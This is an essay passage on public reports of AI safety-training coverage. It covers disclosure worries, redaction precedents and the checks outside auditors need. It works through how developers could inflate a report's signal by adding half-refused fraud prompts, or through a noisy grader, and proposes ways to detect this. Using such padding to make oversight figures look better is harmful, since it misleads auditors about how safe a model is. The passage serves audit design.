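Developers have reasons to hesitate to publish such a report. Anthropic explained, when it asked one of its models to review a draft of the Fable 5.1 card, that it didn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information or draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model. Both concerns apply here, because counts of prompts and visits would show rivals how a company divides its training effort, and a row labelled "uniformly unsafe" would show criminals which requests to try.

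The concern about rivals is easier to address. Shares and states reveal much less than counts, and a public table could leave out the number of visits.

Misuse is a more serious worry, but how serious depends on the category. Anyone can find out whether a public model helps with fraud by asking it a few times, and developers already publish weak results by category. Anthropic's card, for example, lists biological weapons and violent extremism among the areas where Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations. But few people would find a narrow gap in knowledge about weapons by chance, so developers could show such a row only to auditors until they have fixed the problem.

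Partial disclosure has precedents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is public with redactions and includes a section on their scope. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

I'd expect the greatest difficulty to come from developers who train for the report itself.

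In the invented table, 3% of the 1,000 fraud groups were mixed. The developers could add 1,000 visits to mild fraud prompts that the model already refuses half the time. About 99% of those groups would be mixed, so the figure for the whole category would rise to 51% and the row would become active. The model would still be as unsafe on the original prompts as before. A noisy grader would also raise the apparent signal, even if the developers added no prompts.

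Developers and auditors can make this harder by tracking the original prompts separately from any additions and by publishing the spread across prompts as well as the total. Above all, a high share of signal should not be the goal. Uniformly safe responses in a category are a good result, and requiring every category to be active would push developers to replace prompts the model has mastered with ones it still fails.

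### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor who receives only the finished table has to trust the company's choice of categories, labels and thresholds. Anthropic had a model review a draft of its own card, and the result suggests that selection is the weak point. The model, which had access to many internal discussions, wrote that the draft was accurate but that its list of blind spots omitted some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of tests could characterise behaviours that rare.

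To check a coverage report, an auditor would need the dated list of categories, the planned prompts with their labels, the rules of every filter, and the rewards from every visit. With those, the auditor can recalculate the table and try other ways of dividing the prompts. The auditor could check the safe-or-unsafe labels against a random sample of the saved answers, chosen by the auditor. With access to the grader, the auditor could also write safe and unsafe answers and see how it scores them.

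The auditor should also be able to test the model as it was before and after the run, using prompts the developers haven't seen. This doesn't require a copy of the weights. Anthropic already lets outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without its harmlessness training, so this part of the audit would extend existing practice.

Checkpoints from the middle of the run would help show that the log is genuine. If the log records eight unsafe answers at every visit to a prompt, but the checkpoint from that point in training refuses the same prompt half the time, either the log is wrong or the checkpoint isn't the model that produced the logged answers.
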